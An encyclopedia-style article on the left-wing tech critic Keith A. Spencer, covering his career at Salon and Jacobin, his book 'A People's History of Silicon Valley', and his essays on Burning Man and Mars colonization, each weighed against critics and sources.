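# Keith A. Spencer: career and writing on Silicon Valley

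## From physics and teaching to editing at Salon

Keith A. Spencer is an American writer and editor who criticizes the technology industry from the political left. He wrote *A People's History of Silicon Valley* (2018), a history of the region from the perspective of its workers and the people it displaced, and was a senior editor at Salon, a left-leaning American online magazine. He came to journalism from physics and school teaching, and that background shows in his choice of subjects. He writes about the conduct of technology companies, but also about the prestige of technical knowledge and what people who have it feel entitled to say.

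### Career

Spencer went to Oberlin College, a liberal arts college in Ohio, in the mid-2000s, as he recalls in his 2019 Salon essay *Why do conservatives hate Oberlin so much*. He studied physics as an undergraduate, then taught science and mathematics for a while in San Francisco and in Menlo Park, the Silicon Valley town where Facebook's parent company has its headquarters.

His first senior post in magazines was editor-in-chief of The Bold Italic, an online magazine that publishes first-person essays about life in San Francisco and does not present itself as a news site. The design firm IDEO and the media company Gannett launched it together in 2009, according to The Bold Italic, and it has changed owners several times since. Its finances were unsettled for much of the 2010s. Nieman Lab (2015), a Harvard publication about the future of journalism, reported in June of that year that the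 magazine would stay within the Bay Area for the next year or so while its management looked for a bigger audience and other ways to earn money. Spencer had left by the time his book came out. Black Spring Press Group's *A People's History of Silicon Valley*, the publisher's page for the book, refers to his editorship in the past tense, as does *Keith A. Spencer*, his author note at UnHerd, a British opinion site that published an essay of his in February 2019.

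By June 2019 Spencer had worked at Salon for two years, so he must have joined around the middle of 2017. In January 2019 he was the magazine's West Coast cover editor and managed its coverage of technology, science and health. Andrew O'Hehir, Salon's executive editor and Spencer's boss, described these roles when he interviewed him about the book in Salon's *From apricots to Apple* (2019). Spencer worked in San Francisco, where the economics podcast Upstream interviewed him at Salon's offices.

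Salon's *Science & Health* section mixes reporting with commentary, on subjects from climate change and access to reproductive health care to astronomy and public health. Spencer wrote as well as edited, and he seems to have used the job largely to write social criticism. Salon's blurb for the filmed version of the O'Hehir interview, *The dark history of Silicon Valley’s rise to power*, says he writes about "innovation and technology", but that description is too narrow. The headlines collected under his name at Salon include "Against meal kits", "The piecemeal welfare state", "How Facebook misunderstands free speech" and "Why solve climate change when you can monetize it?" Another piece is about the critic Curtis White, who had written a book against the cultural authority of science. Most of these headlines point to arguments about business and politics, even when the starting point was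 a new variety of apple or climate change.

Spencer wrote in the Oberlin essay that violent threats had twice forced the staff to leave the office during his two years there, and that suspicious packages and threatening letters came every few months. He blamed right-wing media for encouraging hatred of the magazine.

Spencer has since left the staff. His Salon author page describes him as "previously a senior editor", lists his subjects as capitalism, science, labor and culture, and links to his Substack newsletter. Jacobin, an American socialist magazine to which he has contributed several essays, lists The Washington Post, Al Jazeera, SFGate and Dissent among the other publications that have run his work. He was still writing for Jacobin in August 2026, when it published *HBO’s Burning Man Documentary Omits the Festival’s Workers*. His Jacobin biography now describes him as a "California-based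 author, editor, and social critic" and doesn't mention a staff job.

### How he came to criticize the industry

Spencer explained his motives in the interview with O'Hehir, who openly called the arrangement "a total inside job". O'Hehir admired the book and raised few objections, so the interview is a good source for Spencer's views but does little to test them.

The reason he explained at most length was the people around him. During his degree and his years of teaching, he spent a lot of time with people trained in science and mathematics, and he came to dislike the way many of them regarded everyone else. He said he got "a big dose" of this as a physics major, among students who thought that understanding physics meant they understood the whole world and could comment on anything in it.

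He also gave his grandfather's eviction from his home in Menlo Park as a source of his critical view of Silicon Valley.

Later he met people in the industry who told him they had studied business or technology because they wanted to change the world. This struck him as odd, since he would have studied politics or art to do that. He attributed their choice to the end of the Cold War, which he thought had convinced many young people that there was no alternative to liberal capitalism. In his view, they had no hope in politics and found some in the industry's talk about the future. His only evidence in the interview is his impressions of the people he had met. Good pay would also draw graduates into technology, and those who went for the money might still prefer to talk about changing the world.

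O'Hehir asked Spencer whether he had anticipated the reckoning over social media that followed the 2016 American election. Spencer replied that he was perhaps a little too young for that, but that he had listened to the people who saw it coming. He remembered a speaker at a Stanford conference in 2005, when Facebook was barely a year old, who warned of a "participatory panopticon". A panopticon is a prison designed so that an unseen guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. In the participatory kind, people willingly hand over their private information.

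### STEM supremacy

Spencer uses the term "STEM supremacy" for an attitude he met among physics students, the belief that science, technology, engineering and mathematics are innately superior to other forms of knowledge. He did not coin the phrase and does not claim to have. As he uses it, it covers both a ranking of subjects, with the quantitative ones at the top, and the belief that mastering a top-ranked subject entitles people to pronounce on all the others.

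O'Hehir cited Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking as famous scientists who came to speak on many questions outside their expertise. Spencer called this a "weird one-way street", saying that plenty of scientists believe they can comment on world affairs, while historians do not generally feel qualified to comment on particle physics.

To explain the ranking, Spencer turned to *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. O'Hehir had suggested that the sciences owe their standing to being quantifiable, and Spencer agreed. He added that, on his reading of Lyotard, religion used to be a reference point that everyone shared, but for many people science and mathematics are now the only universal one left. If so, people who share no other authority will still accept a number, and can use it to settle an argument that an appeal to history or morality would not.

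That is a loose reading of Lyotard, whose best-known claim is that postmodern societies have lost faith in grand narratives, including those that once justified science, such as the idea that knowledge will emancipate humanity. Lyotard thought that efficiency took their place, so that institutions come to value knowledge for the performance it yields. He also held that science has its own rules and cannot use them to validate other kinds of discourse. Spencer did not mention this last idea, though it would have helped him more than the one he borrowed, because it gives a reason why a physicist's authority should not extend beyond physics.

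Spencer's complaint plausibly describes how some scientists behave, but his evidence for it is thin. He generalized from his classmates and from people he later met around technology, and undergraduates who have just discovered that they are good at something difficult are a poor sample of working scientists. Historians could also keep quiet about quarks while physicists talk about elections without either group thinking its own subject superior. Following a dispute in particle physics takes years of mathematics, but wars and taxes affect everyone, and nobody needs a qualification to hold a view on them.

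Even if the habit is as common as Spencer thinks, that would not show that what the scientists say is wrong. Einstein's political opinions have to be judged on political grounds, whether or not he was overconfident. The complaint does, however, weaken the appeal to credentials. When a software engineer expects people to believe his views on housing because he is good at mathematics, they can fairly ask instead what he knows about housing. They then have to listen to his answer, which may be a good one.

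Spencer is unlikely to want a stricter rule than that, because a ban on writing outside one's field would exclude most of his own work. He is a physics graduate who writes about labor, capitalism and culture.

The word "innately" is also important in his definition. Measurement is clearly the best way to answer some questions, such as whether a vaccine prevents a disease, and a scientist who says so is not a supremacist in Spencer's sense. He objects to assuming that measurement has the same advantage on questions where nobody has established it, such as what a city owes its long-standing tenants. He does not object to expertise itself. In the Oberlin essay he accused the college's right-wing critics of anti-intellectualism and quoted the Italian novelist and critic Umberto Eco, who described distrust of intellectuals as a symptom of fascism. Spencer wants the humanities and the arts to have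 equal standing with the sciences, but he is not asking for less science.

### Computationalism

In the same interview, Spencer also discussed the urge to produce more numbers, which he called computationalism and defined as the idea that counting everything a person does or thinks is inherently good. His usage is unrelated to computationalism in the philosophy of mind, the theory that the mind is a kind of computer.

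One of his two examples was the push to put computers in schools and to teach coding in elementary and middle school. He said Silicon Valley and its foundations tell the public that these things are innately good and that everyone needs to know more about computing. The other was the Apple Watch, which counts its wearer's steps whatever they are doing. "It's automatic," Spencer said. "You don't have a choice." The watch is designed on the assumption that anyone would want their steps counted.

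The school example doesn't fit Spencer's definition well. A child who learns to code is not counting anything, and a school might teach coding for the same reason it teaches music, or because parents hope it will lead to a job. His objection is convincing only where nobody has asked what the lessons are for or what they replace. He didn't name any program or foundation where this was the case, so the example remains a suspicion about motives.

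The watch is closer to what he means. His remark about choice is too strong if taken literally, since nobody has to buy the watch or look at the number, but he has a point about defaults. The manufacturer decided that steps were worth counting, and the wearer gets a running total without asking for one. The total is useful to somebody who has chosen to walk more, because it helps them meet that goal. Computationalism in Spencer's sense begins when the goal no longer matters and a higher number becomes its own reward. A step counter alone can't show which is happening, because both kinds of wearer use the same device.

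Spencer's own view of the industry raises another difficulty. He told O'Hehir that technology firms are fundamentally like carmakers or snack companies because their goal is to make money. A company with that goal could count steps because customers will pay for the feature, without believing that counting is good in itself. The two ideas are compatible if the belief is mainly the customers' and companies encourage it to sell watches. Spencer made a similar argument about social media, though not about the watch. He argued that the industry had worked to make constant sharing seem normal because it profits from the time people spend on their screens.

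The Oberlin essay, published five months after the interview, describes a way of life he saw as an alternative to all this counting. Spencer remembered a student obsessed with the culture of the nineteenth-century British Royal Navy, who held a weekly evening of sea shanties and "grog" in a dormitory lounge. The student wrote a proposal to the student-run activities board and put on a Royal Naval Ball in the atrium of the science center, with 20 dishes of period food, a violinist and a line dance. Spencer was grateful for the experience and described colleges like Oberlin as small welfare states that let people pursue odd interests. He imagined that a society after capitalism would support work outside what people usually call "productive", which he thought "has always been an arbitrary category anyway".

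He could object to the watch without going nearly that far. A person can find automatic step counts pointless, and be glad that a college paid for the ball, while still thinking that some work produces more of what other people need than other work does. A welfare state that paid for eccentric hobbies would still need someone to count roughly how much it could afford to spend on them.

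## A People's History of Silicon Valley

Eyewear Publishing, a London press whose books Black Spring Press Group now sells, published Spencer's book in November 2018 as part of its Squint series. The book is about 228 small pages long and is subtitled *How the Tech Industry Exploits Workers, Erodes Privacy and Undermines Democracy*. The original plan seems to have been milder. In a blurb still on the e-book lender Hoopla, the title is *A Brief History of Silicon Valley* and the story starts at the beginning of the twentieth century. In the publisher's current description, it starts with the colonization of the Bay Area.

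The table of contents lists eight chapters in roughly chronological order. The first two are "A trip around Silicon Valley" and "From shellmounds to microchips". Shellmounds are large heaps of shell and earth that the region's original inhabitants built up over centuries and often used for burials. The next four chapters, "Tech 1.0: before the Internet", "The Web displaces everything", "The social Web" and "The smartphone", cover the industry into the 2010s. The last two are "The surveillance state" and "Technology or democracy?"

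### A place and an industry

Spencer modeled his book on Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States* (1980), which retold American history from the side of the people who lost by it. He told Andrew O'Hehir of Salon that he wanted to do the same for the workers who made Silicon Valley and the people it displaced. Zinn wrote about a country with borders, but Silicon Valley is both a stretch of suburbs south of San Francisco and a name for an industry with customers and suppliers everywhere. Spencer therefore wrote what he called a "dual history", which begins with the place and later follows the industry worldwide. The industry's leading companies weren't all based in the Valley. Spencer named Microsoft, IBM and Apple as the leaders in the years before the web, and only Apple had its headquarters there.

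The local half begins with farmland. The Santa Clara Valley still had many fruit and nut orchards in the 1970s, and Spencer's family once grew apricots, plums and walnuts. He says that evictions and rising prices have since pushed out every relative he had there, including a grandfather who lost his Menlo Park home at 90. The family is an awkward example of displacement, because his great-great-grandmother came west by covered wagon around the 1870s, after settlers had taken the land from the people who lived there before. Evicting a man of 90 is still cruel, but the displaced people in this history belong to different groups with different grievances.

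Semiconductor production grew up in the same valley, and Spencer stresses that military demand funded it. The defense industry wanted integrated circuits for the missiles that would carry nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union. This part of his account is sound, and an essay in The New York Review of Books gives much the same history, starting earlier with radio and then describing heavy demand from the Pentagon after the Second World War.

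For the worldwide half, he follows the products back to the people who make them, in the Foxconn factories in China that assemble many Apple devices and in the mines of the Democratic Republic of Congo. He told O'Hehir that the Congolese metals go into microchips, but cobalt and tantalum, the country's best-known exports to the electronics industry, go mostly into the batteries and capacitors of the same phones. Other writers had already described this supply chain. Two years earlier, Qiu's *Goodbye iSlave* traced it from Congo's mines through Foxconn to the iPhone's users, and drew a parallel with Atlantic slavery. Spencer's contribution was to cover the miners and the evicted tenants together in one short book for general readers.

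### Technology and progress

The book's main argument, as Spencer explained it to O'Hehir, is that tech companies' claim to be visionary deserves no more trust than the same claim would from a snack company. People in Western societies equate technology with progress, he argued, so an industry with "tech" in its name benefits from being credited with progress whatever its companies do. But like carmakers and snack makers, he said, those companies are simply out to make money.

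The conclusion follows, but it is modest. Carmakers also wanted to make money, and they still changed how almost everyone lives, for better and worse. The profit motive gives readers less reason to believe the industry's account of itself, but it does not show that the account is false. To support the charges in his subtitle, Spencer needs evidence of harm and some reason to think that technology can advance without bringing progress.

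*In the Bay Area, technology has gone hand in hand with imperialism* (Spencer, 2018), an excerpt from the book reprinted in Salon, compares the Ohlone peoples with the Spanish missionaries who colonized them in the eighteenth century. About 10,000 Ohlone lived around the bay, in small groups that spoke at least eight languages. They ate acorns, shellfish, berries and game, kept no livestock, and used controlled burns to keep the land productive. Missionaries reported with surprise that the Ohlone gave away what they had and recognized no superiors. The Spanish held them in missions by force and whipped those who refused to work, and epidemics killed hundreds in the 1790s. By 1777 Mission Santa Clara, in the city where Intel now has its headquarters, had pigs, chickens, corn and wheat, and the missionaries could not understand why the Ohlone still preferred the forest.

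Spencer asks which side had the more advanced technology. He thinks the answer is open, since the Ohlone had kept the region ecologically stable for a thousand years. His modern parallel is the Juicero, a $400 Wi-Fi-connected juicer backed by $120 million from investors. It could only squeeze the company's own sealed packs, and a Bloomberg reporter found that squeezing them by hand was faster.

The Ohlone comparison shows that there is no single scale of "advanced", since a method can be better at preserving a landscape and worse at feeding millions of people from it. The Juicero is a much less useful example for Spencer, because customers and investors abandoned it and the company closed. People who equate technology with progress can accept that some gadgets are bad as long as those gadgets disappear, so he needed an example that made life worse and survived.

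Spencer also understates the collapse of California's native population. He writes that it fell from an estimated 310,000 to 100,000 over the nineteenth century, but the historian Benjamin Madley puts it at about 30,000 by 1870, after two decades of killing, hunger and disease under American rule.

A bigger problem is that the theory behind the passage attributes to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg a fatalism he rejected. Spencer describes technology as a system of thinking that can take over "like an infection". He then paraphrases Feenberg as holding that it spreads until it shapes all of social life, with retreat as the only escape. Feenberg wrote almost exactly that in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), but he was summarizing Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger. His own view was that societies can redesign technology democratically.

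In the book's last chapter, Spencer asks "Technology or democracy?" If Ellul and Heidegger were right, society has to choose, and changing who owns the companies would solve very little. If the problem is the profit motive, as the comparison with carmakers implies, society could have both by changing the owners or the rules. Spencer uses both explanations without choosing between them, although they call for different remedies.

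### Programmers and their bosses

Spencer is more convincing when he writes about the industry's own employees. In *Why so many tech workers worship their CEOs* (2018), another passage that Salon reprinted, he wrote that most programmers work for wages and few belong to a union, yet many identify with the founders they work for. He borrowed the term "professional-managerial class" from the social critics John and Barbara Ehrenreich, who used it for salaried people who sell their labor but feel closer to the owners than to manual workers. A former Google subcontractor whom he calls Danielle told him that many tech workers see themselves as future entrepreneurs, and that she thinks the companies encourage this on purpose.

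Spencer's examples come mostly from Apple. Daniel Kottke, a college friend and housemate of Steve Jobs, worked for the company when it was still in a garage, but he got no stock options because he was an hourly employee. Before Apple went public, another engineer offered to match any stock Jobs gave Kottke, and Jobs said he would give him none. In 1992 Apple's managers told 30 programmers to rewrite a million lines of code within a year. One of the programmers went to jail that December after attacking his roommate, and another killed himself. Spencer took these stories from a biography of Jobs and from The New York Times. Two breakdowns on one project can't show how common such pressure was.

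Spencer's wage-fixing example is harder to dismiss. Executives at Apple, Google and other companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, and shared wage data, until the US Justice Department uncovered the arrangement in 2010. A class action ended in a $415 million settlement in 2015. Spencer estimates the lost pay at $9 billion, which is probably too high. The workers' lawyers were seeking about $3 billion, which antitrust law could have tripled. The settlement covered only about a seventh of even the $3 billion.

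The most common argument that programmers don't need a union is that they can always take a better offer elsewhere. The case is evidence against this, because their employers had agreed to stop those offers. Still, a union might not have discovered the agreement, and programmers might not vote for a union. Spencer quotes a 1983 Associated Press report that gave good pay and benefits as one reason the Valley had no unions, and many programmers may have judged correctly that they were doing well.

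Spencer is less careful with profit per employee, which he uses as a sign of exploitation. For the 2013 fiscal year he gives $460,000 for Apple, $270,000 for Google and $236,000 for Facebook. Apple's figure includes its store staff but not the workers who assemble its products, since Foxconn employs them. Counting them would have made the profit per worker far lower and the average pay lower too. Spencer should have noticed that they were missing, especially in a people's history that discusses Foxconn elsewhere.

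### The participatory panopticon

Spencer did not tell O'Hehir who had warned of a "participatory panopticon" at Stanford in 2005, but it was almost certainly the futurist Jamais Cascio. The nonprofit that organized a conference at Stanford that September listed Cascio as a speaker, with a talk titled "Rise of the Participatory Panopticon" (Acceleration Studies Foundation, 2005). Artificial intelligence was one of the conference's two themes, but Spencer did not mention it in his conversation with O'Hehir or in the two passages from the book that Salon reprinted.

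Spencer said the prediction had come true as surveillance capitalism, a term the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff made famous with her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In her account, companies such as Google and Facebook collect more data about people's behavior than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers.

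Cascio (2023), in *BANI and the Participatory Panopticon*, explained that he was instead thinking of portable devices with good cameras, constant network connections and cheap data storage, which would let ordinary people record one another all the time. The watchers would be friends and strangers as well as the authorities. Treder (2009), in *Participatory Panopticon's Bumpy Road*, described the forecast in the same way and said it was not only about a government Big Brother or a handful of "corporate siblings". Cascio also saw benefits. Citizens' recordings have made police violence much harder for institutions to ignore, and he still thinks it critical that the public can watch the powerful. He admits he was wrong about other things, such as expecting people to wear devices that recorded constantly.

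The two men also disagree about the cause. Cascio argued from the start that the panopticon would emerge from many separate choices, each reasonable and desirable. Spencer thinks companies had to create the habit of sharing, and he told O'Hehir that the camera on the front of a phone shows what its makers want people to do with it. But Apple introduced the iPhone's front camera in 2010 to sell video calls, and it was largely users who turned it into a device for photographing themselves. Companies then built profitable products around what users were doing, so both accounts are partly true.

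Spencer merged the two ideas and lost a distinction he needed. A law against selling behavioral data would hurt Facebook's business but wouldn't stop a neighbor from filming people with a phone. Banning the filming of strangers would stop the neighbor, but it would also stop witnesses from filming a violent police officer.

His most sweeping claim about social media is that its "ultimate goal" is to turn the self into a brand, so that people do nothing without considering how it will affect the brand. He recalled that activists in the 2000s complained that the law treated corporations as people, and said that many individuals now want to be brands. The claim describes people who make a living from posting well, but it is less true of the many users who mostly read what others write. It also seems inconsistent with his own account of the companies, in which their goal is money. Getting people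 to manage their image in public is one way to keep them looking at a screen, which earns the companies advertising revenue.

### An ordinary industry?

O'Hehir compared the internet to Gutenberg's printing press. Spencer replied that the web had become a mixture of a printing press, a telephone, a telegraph, a map, an encyclopedia, a television and a radio, and that it "doesn't quite have any historical analogs". Earlier in the conversation, he had said there was "not really anything different about" the industry.

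He can hold both views if he means that companies with ordinary motives are making unprecedented products. That is probably the most defensible version of his argument, but he would have to concede that the industry's boast of changing the world is partly true, and could dispute only whether the change is good. The carmakers would also be a less useful guide to policy. Governments learned over decades to require seat belts and crash tests, and nobody has an equally tested list of rules for a product that combines seven older ones.

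Just before bringing up Gutenberg, O'Hehir asked whether the industry had caused people's growing isolation or merely taken advantage of it. Spencer talked about inequality instead, saying that the industry had created a lot of it and "decimated a lot of middle-class communities", but that the world was bound to become far more unequal anyway.

Spencer's honest answer weakens the book's case on national inequality, because much of what readers might blame on technology companies would have happened without them. It weakens his case on the Bay Area less, because highly paid newcomers there were competing with his grandfather for the same houses. Even there, the companies share the blame with the cities and homeowners who for decades stopped developers from building enough homes. Spencer offered no view on the cause of isolation, which O'Hehir had asked about.

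### Two other histories and the book's reception

*A people's history of computing in the United States* (Rankin, 2018) came out in the same year as Spencer's book. It describes students and teachers who shared computers over academic networks in New Hampshire, Minnesota and Illinois in the 1960s and 1970s. They sent messages, programmed music and poems, and wrote games, including *The Oregon Trail*. Bunk's review, *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, presents Rankin's book as an attack on the myth that a few brilliant men invented personal computing.

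Spencer attacks the same myth, but he writes mostly about people harmed by the industry, while Rankin writes about people who built something. Her history is therefore a better answer than his to the question in his last chapter title. She shows that years before Apple existed, people treated computing as a commons, a resource that its users share and run together. The commons had limits, because Dartmouth College, the center of the New Hampshire network, did not admit women as regular undergraduates until 1972. Still, Rankin gives a working example of the partly democratic technology that Feenberg thought possible.

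Malcolm Harris's *Palo Alto* (2023) is closer to Spencer's book in subject and politics, and more than three times as long. According to Dispatches' review, *Heart of Darkness*, Harris traces the Valley's worst tendencies back through Cold War weapons, eugenics and Herbert Hoover's anticommunism to the gold rush and the genocide of California's Indigenous peoples. Spencer also starts with colonization, but he connects it to the present through a "technological" way of thinking. Harris makes the connection through capitalism, and so avoids Spencer's problem of blaming two causes.

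Gary Kamiya complained in The New York Times that Malcolm Harris's *Palo Alto* was a work of Marxist grand theory, in which capitalism is the root of all evil. *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (2023), published by the progressive San Francisco news site 48 Hills, replied that Kamiya was deriding the book for being what it is. Kamiya's complaint applies less to Spencer, partly because Spencer is less consistent than Harris.

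No major newspaper or academic journal seems to have reviewed Spencer's book. Most of the attention came from friendly outlets. Salon printed the two passages and an interview with him by his boss. The podcast Upstream, whose producer Robert R. Raymond interviewed him, praised Spencer for going beyond familiar targets such as Uber and Airbnb to argue that the industry is exploitative at its core. None of these people had much reason to challenge him on the figures or on Feenberg.

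On Litsy, a social network for readers, a user who grew up in the area recommended the book as "a quick and easy read" about where the industry's money comes from. The user, whose parents live a few blocks from Apple's headquarters, liked the area but said friends had left because of the $16 cocktails and the rent.

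## Essays on Burning Man, Mars, tech billionaires and AI

Spencer was writing about tech billionaires before he joined Salon. In his main essays on them, which are about Burning Man and Mars, he worries that rich people will pay for a new society and then expect to run it.

### Burning Man and its rich guests

Jacobin published Spencer's essay *Why the Rich Love Burning Man* in August 2015, and ZNetwork later reprinted it. Burning Man is a weeklong festival in Nevada's Black Rock Desert, where about 60,000 people build a temporary city, ban money and advertising from it, and burn a giant wooden figure. The city runs on gifts, and everyone who comes has to bring something for the others. Spencer concedes that this sounds like a socialist utopia, but he argues that people with more money decide in practice what kind of city it will be, because they can bring more. They pay for the biggest camps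 and choose the artists, and nobody votes on any of it. Some of them do no building and stay in "turnkey camps", which paid workers set up and run for them.

Spencer's best evidence about Burning Man comes from a camp that the venture capitalist Jim Tananbaum ran there in 2014, at about $17,000 per person. An anonymous worker said the staff worked fifteen to twenty hours a day for a flat $180, or $9 to $12 an hour with no overtime. The festival's census is weaker evidence. The share of attendees earning more than $300,000 a year rose from 1.4% in 2010 to 2.7% in 2014, but more than 97% still earned less. Spencer says the figure matters because the richest have an outsize presence at the festival, but that is the claim he needed to prove. The ticket price, which rose from $35 in 1994 to $390 in 2015, is probably a better sign of who can afford to come.

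Spencer thinks people who attend Burning Man apply its lessons elsewhere. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 gift of $100 million to the public schools of Newark, New Jersey. Communities normally elect the boards that run their schools, and Spencer says the gift undermined that process by putting technocrats and private donors in charge. He overlooked that the state had taken over Newark's schools in 1995, and that the elected board had only an advisory role by the time of the gift. The donation took advantage of an existing lack of local democracy.

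He also compares the festival's donors to Andrew Carnegie, whose name is on Pittsburgh's libraries although steelworkers earned the money. Carnegie usually gave a library only if the town agreed to pay its running costs out of taxes. This arrangement combined charity with public funding, but Spencer writes as if one must replace the other.

Spencer traces the problem to the festival's ideas. Some early organizers admired the Situationists, a group of French leftists who wanted to turn cities into places of play and revolt. In his view, the festival kept the play but "never had a radical critique at its core", by which he seems to mean an account of who holds power and how others could get some of it. It had "radical self-expression" instead, which he calls a "Randian" ideal, after Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest. He says this ideal would suit a social media company, which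 profits from the unpaid work people put into displaying themselves. By this account, rich libertarians can love Burning Man because they don't have to give up any of their beliefs to take part.

Brian Doherty, a senior editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, answered Spencer the same month in *Yes, Burning Man Is Pretty Libertarian in Many Respects* (2015). Doherty, who had attended since 1995 and written a history of the festival, agreed with much of Spencer's description but took it as praise. He wrote that rich people go because it's fun, and that anyone who can't enjoy the week because somebody else has a better dinner should examine their own envy. If the festival had declined, he argued, the cause was the growing number of rules and police, which made it more like a modern democracy.

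Doherty's best point is that attendance is voluntary. People who chose to come and can leave have little need for a vote on the sculptures. Newark's children had no such choice, and Doherty only remarked sarcastically on how well democratic control had served them, which repeats Spencer's mistake about who ran the schools. His advice to ignore the luxury camps doesn't help people working 16-hour shifts at them. He also admits that the festival is a "fantasy mini-anarchy" that can last only briefly and depends on the leisure and wealth of the society outside. If he is right, it would be a poor model for the libertarian state that Spencer predicted people would remember it for.

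The response in the organizers' own publication, Burning Man Journal, was angrier. In *Your Political Agenda Is as Boring as It Is Irrelevant* (2015), a writer who goes by Caveat Magister pointed out that the festival has ten principles and ranks none of them first. This seriously weakens Spencer's diagnosis, because the principles include communal effort and gifting, which have little in common with Ayn Rand's ideas. Magister also said that hardly anyone at the festival had noticed Tananbaum's camp, and that Spencer had ignored the ordinary attendees who make the event what it is.

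That charge is only partly fair, because although Spencer named no ordinary attendees, he quoted some of their complaints about guests who paid others to do their work, and he relied on the anonymous worker's account. According to a commenter under Magister's reply, Spencer's author note described him as a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a "retired Burner", so he knew the festival first-hand. Another commenter said that the luxury camps had affected people who never saw them, because the camps' guests and hired help took tickets that others wanted.

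Magister's larger complaint was that Spencer judged art and fun by their politics. Spencer does this in places, but he can ask who decides how a city of 60,000 people looks without claiming that its art must have the right message.

Status at the festival doesn't depend only on billionaires. Public Seminar's *Burning Man's Experimental Dreampolitics* (2018), which draws on interviews with attendees, describes people introducing themselves by the name of their camp, and camps nearer the center have more prestige. On this view, the costumes hide inequality without reducing it. By 2023, Spencer's kind of criticism had become a popular joke. When floods stopped cars from leaving that year, an attendee complained in RealClearBooks' *Escaping the Online Discourse to Burning Man* (2023) about viral posts that gloated over wealthy elites and a failed "libertarian utopia".

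Spencer has written about the festival again for Jacobin at least twice. According to the summary of one piece, Burning Man "wanted to escape capitalism's ills" but recreated them. This is kinder to the founders than the 2015 essay, in which the festival never had a critique of capitalism, though an editor may have written the summary. In the other piece, from August 2026, he says an HBO documentary made with the organizers' approval leaves out the underpaid workers who put on the event every year. Low pay is a stronger subject for him than the guest list, because a worker who is owed overtime has a grievance whether or not the festival is a libertarian utopia. Doherty's point that attendance is voluntary doesn't resolve that grievance.

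### Mars without Musk

Spencer likes the idea of people living on Mars. His February 2017 Jacobin essay, *Keep the Red Planet Red*, is subtitled "Sure, let's colonize Mars — but without Elon Musk's help", and he called himself a space enthusiast in Salon later that year. He wrote in Jacobin that the American and Soviet space programs had both paid for research into settling the planet before people began to look to private groups such as Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. He wanted colonization to be publicly funded and democratically controlled. He argued that it could create so much inequality and oppression that nobody could rationally begin it without "political consensus" and a plan for keeping the colony democratic.

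*Against Mars-a-Lago*, the Salon essay, is the angrier of the two. Its title is a pun on Donald Trump's Florida resort, and Spencer wrote it in response to Musk's announcement in September 2017 that SpaceX would send cargo to Mars by 2022. Spencer claimed that colonization by private corporations had always ended badly for everyone except the shareholders. His main example was the East India Company, which took control of Bengal in 1765, collected its taxes and had a private army of more than 200,000 men by the early nineteenth century.

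Mars has no inhabitants to tax or conquer, as Spencer partly acknowledged, so the people at risk would be the company's own workers. He reasoned that tourism would be the only business, because nothing on Mars would be worth the cost of shipping it to Earth. A resort would need housekeepers, and their employer would control their food, water and oxygen as well as their wages. They would have no government to complain to. Spencer thought this could lead to indentured servitude or even slavery.

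Spencer got an important part of Musk's plan wrong. He described a million tourists paying $200,000 each for a round trip, but Musk envisioned a self-sustaining city of a million people and hoped settlers would pay $200,000 each to move there. The error does little to weaken Spencer's criticism, because settlers would depend on the company for air at least as heavily as hotel staff would. In January 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that people without money could take out loans for the trip and that Mars would have plenty of jobs, which makes Spencer's fear of indentured labor look more reasonable than it did in 2017.

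Spencer also wrote that social and political questions didn't seem to interest Musk. Yet in 2016 Musk had said that the government of Mars would most likely be a direct democracy, with people voting on the laws themselves. Spencer could fairly have asked who would hold Musk to that. Instead he repeated hints from people who had worked with Musk that Musk might be a sociopath. Those hints aren't a diagnosis and add nothing to the argument. If unchecked control of the air supply is dangerous, it is dangerous even under a kind owner, who can change his mind or sell the company.

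The claim that workers on Mars would have no rights is legally too strong. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, and the crew of a ship registered in the United States stays under American jurisdiction. SpaceX seems to want looser rules. In 2020 it put a clause in the terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet service, under which customers recognize Mars as a "free planet" where no Earth government has authority. Even if the law protected workers, an inspector would need months to reach them. The East India Company also operated under a Crown charter, which did little to protect the people of Bengal.

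A harder question for Spencer is whether a state would do better. His own book describes missions that whipped the Ohlone, and these belonged to the Spanish crown and the Catholic Church, not to a company. Public ownership is therefore not enough, and control must also be democratic. His closing slogan, "Explore Mars democratically, or keep it in the sky", rightly stresses this. He adapted it from a T-shirt that the writer Thomas Frank had seen in a West Virginia coal town, which said to mine the coal with a union or leave it in the ground. But he did not explain how the first few hundred settlers could govern themselves while a government or company on Earth paid for their air.

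In Paste's *Mars Colonization is the Wrong Kind of Progress*, Tom Syverson agreed with Spencer that settlement should be public and democratic, but argued that humanity first has to earn the right to go by treating people decently on Earth. A Mars colony is hard to justify, he wrote, "when we still do not give poor people medicine." This is a fair point about budgets, but as a condition for leaving Earth it would also rule out almost any other new project, since no society has ever managed to treat everyone decently before starting one.

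The 2022 date passed without a cargo flight to Mars. In 2025, *The Mars Dream Is Back* in The New Atlantis still described Starship, the rocket meant for the job, as "soon" to be operational. SpaceX has nevertheless made spaceflight far cheaper. According to *The Mars Delusion* in Noema, launching a kilogram cost more than $54,000 in the shuttle era and now costs about $1,500. The split between public and private that Spencer relied on has also blurred, because Trump promised in his January 2025 inaugural address to send American astronauts to Mars. Such a flight would have an elected government behind it, but hardly the political consensus Spencer had asked for.

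### A lifeboat for humanity

Spencer's *Against Mars-a-Lago* leaves out Musk's main argument for settling Mars, which is that people there would carry on if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth. *Colonizing Mars*, in Stranger's Guide, quotes the "defensive reason" Musk gave in 2015, which was to ensure that "the light of consciousness" does not go out.

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, makes a more careful case for settling Mars. It puts the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at no more than about one in a million per year. Risks that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, are much higher, and new ones keep appearing. Extinction would kill everyone then alive and prevent all future generations. A settlement on Mars would be hard for a disease to reach, and it might survive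 dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

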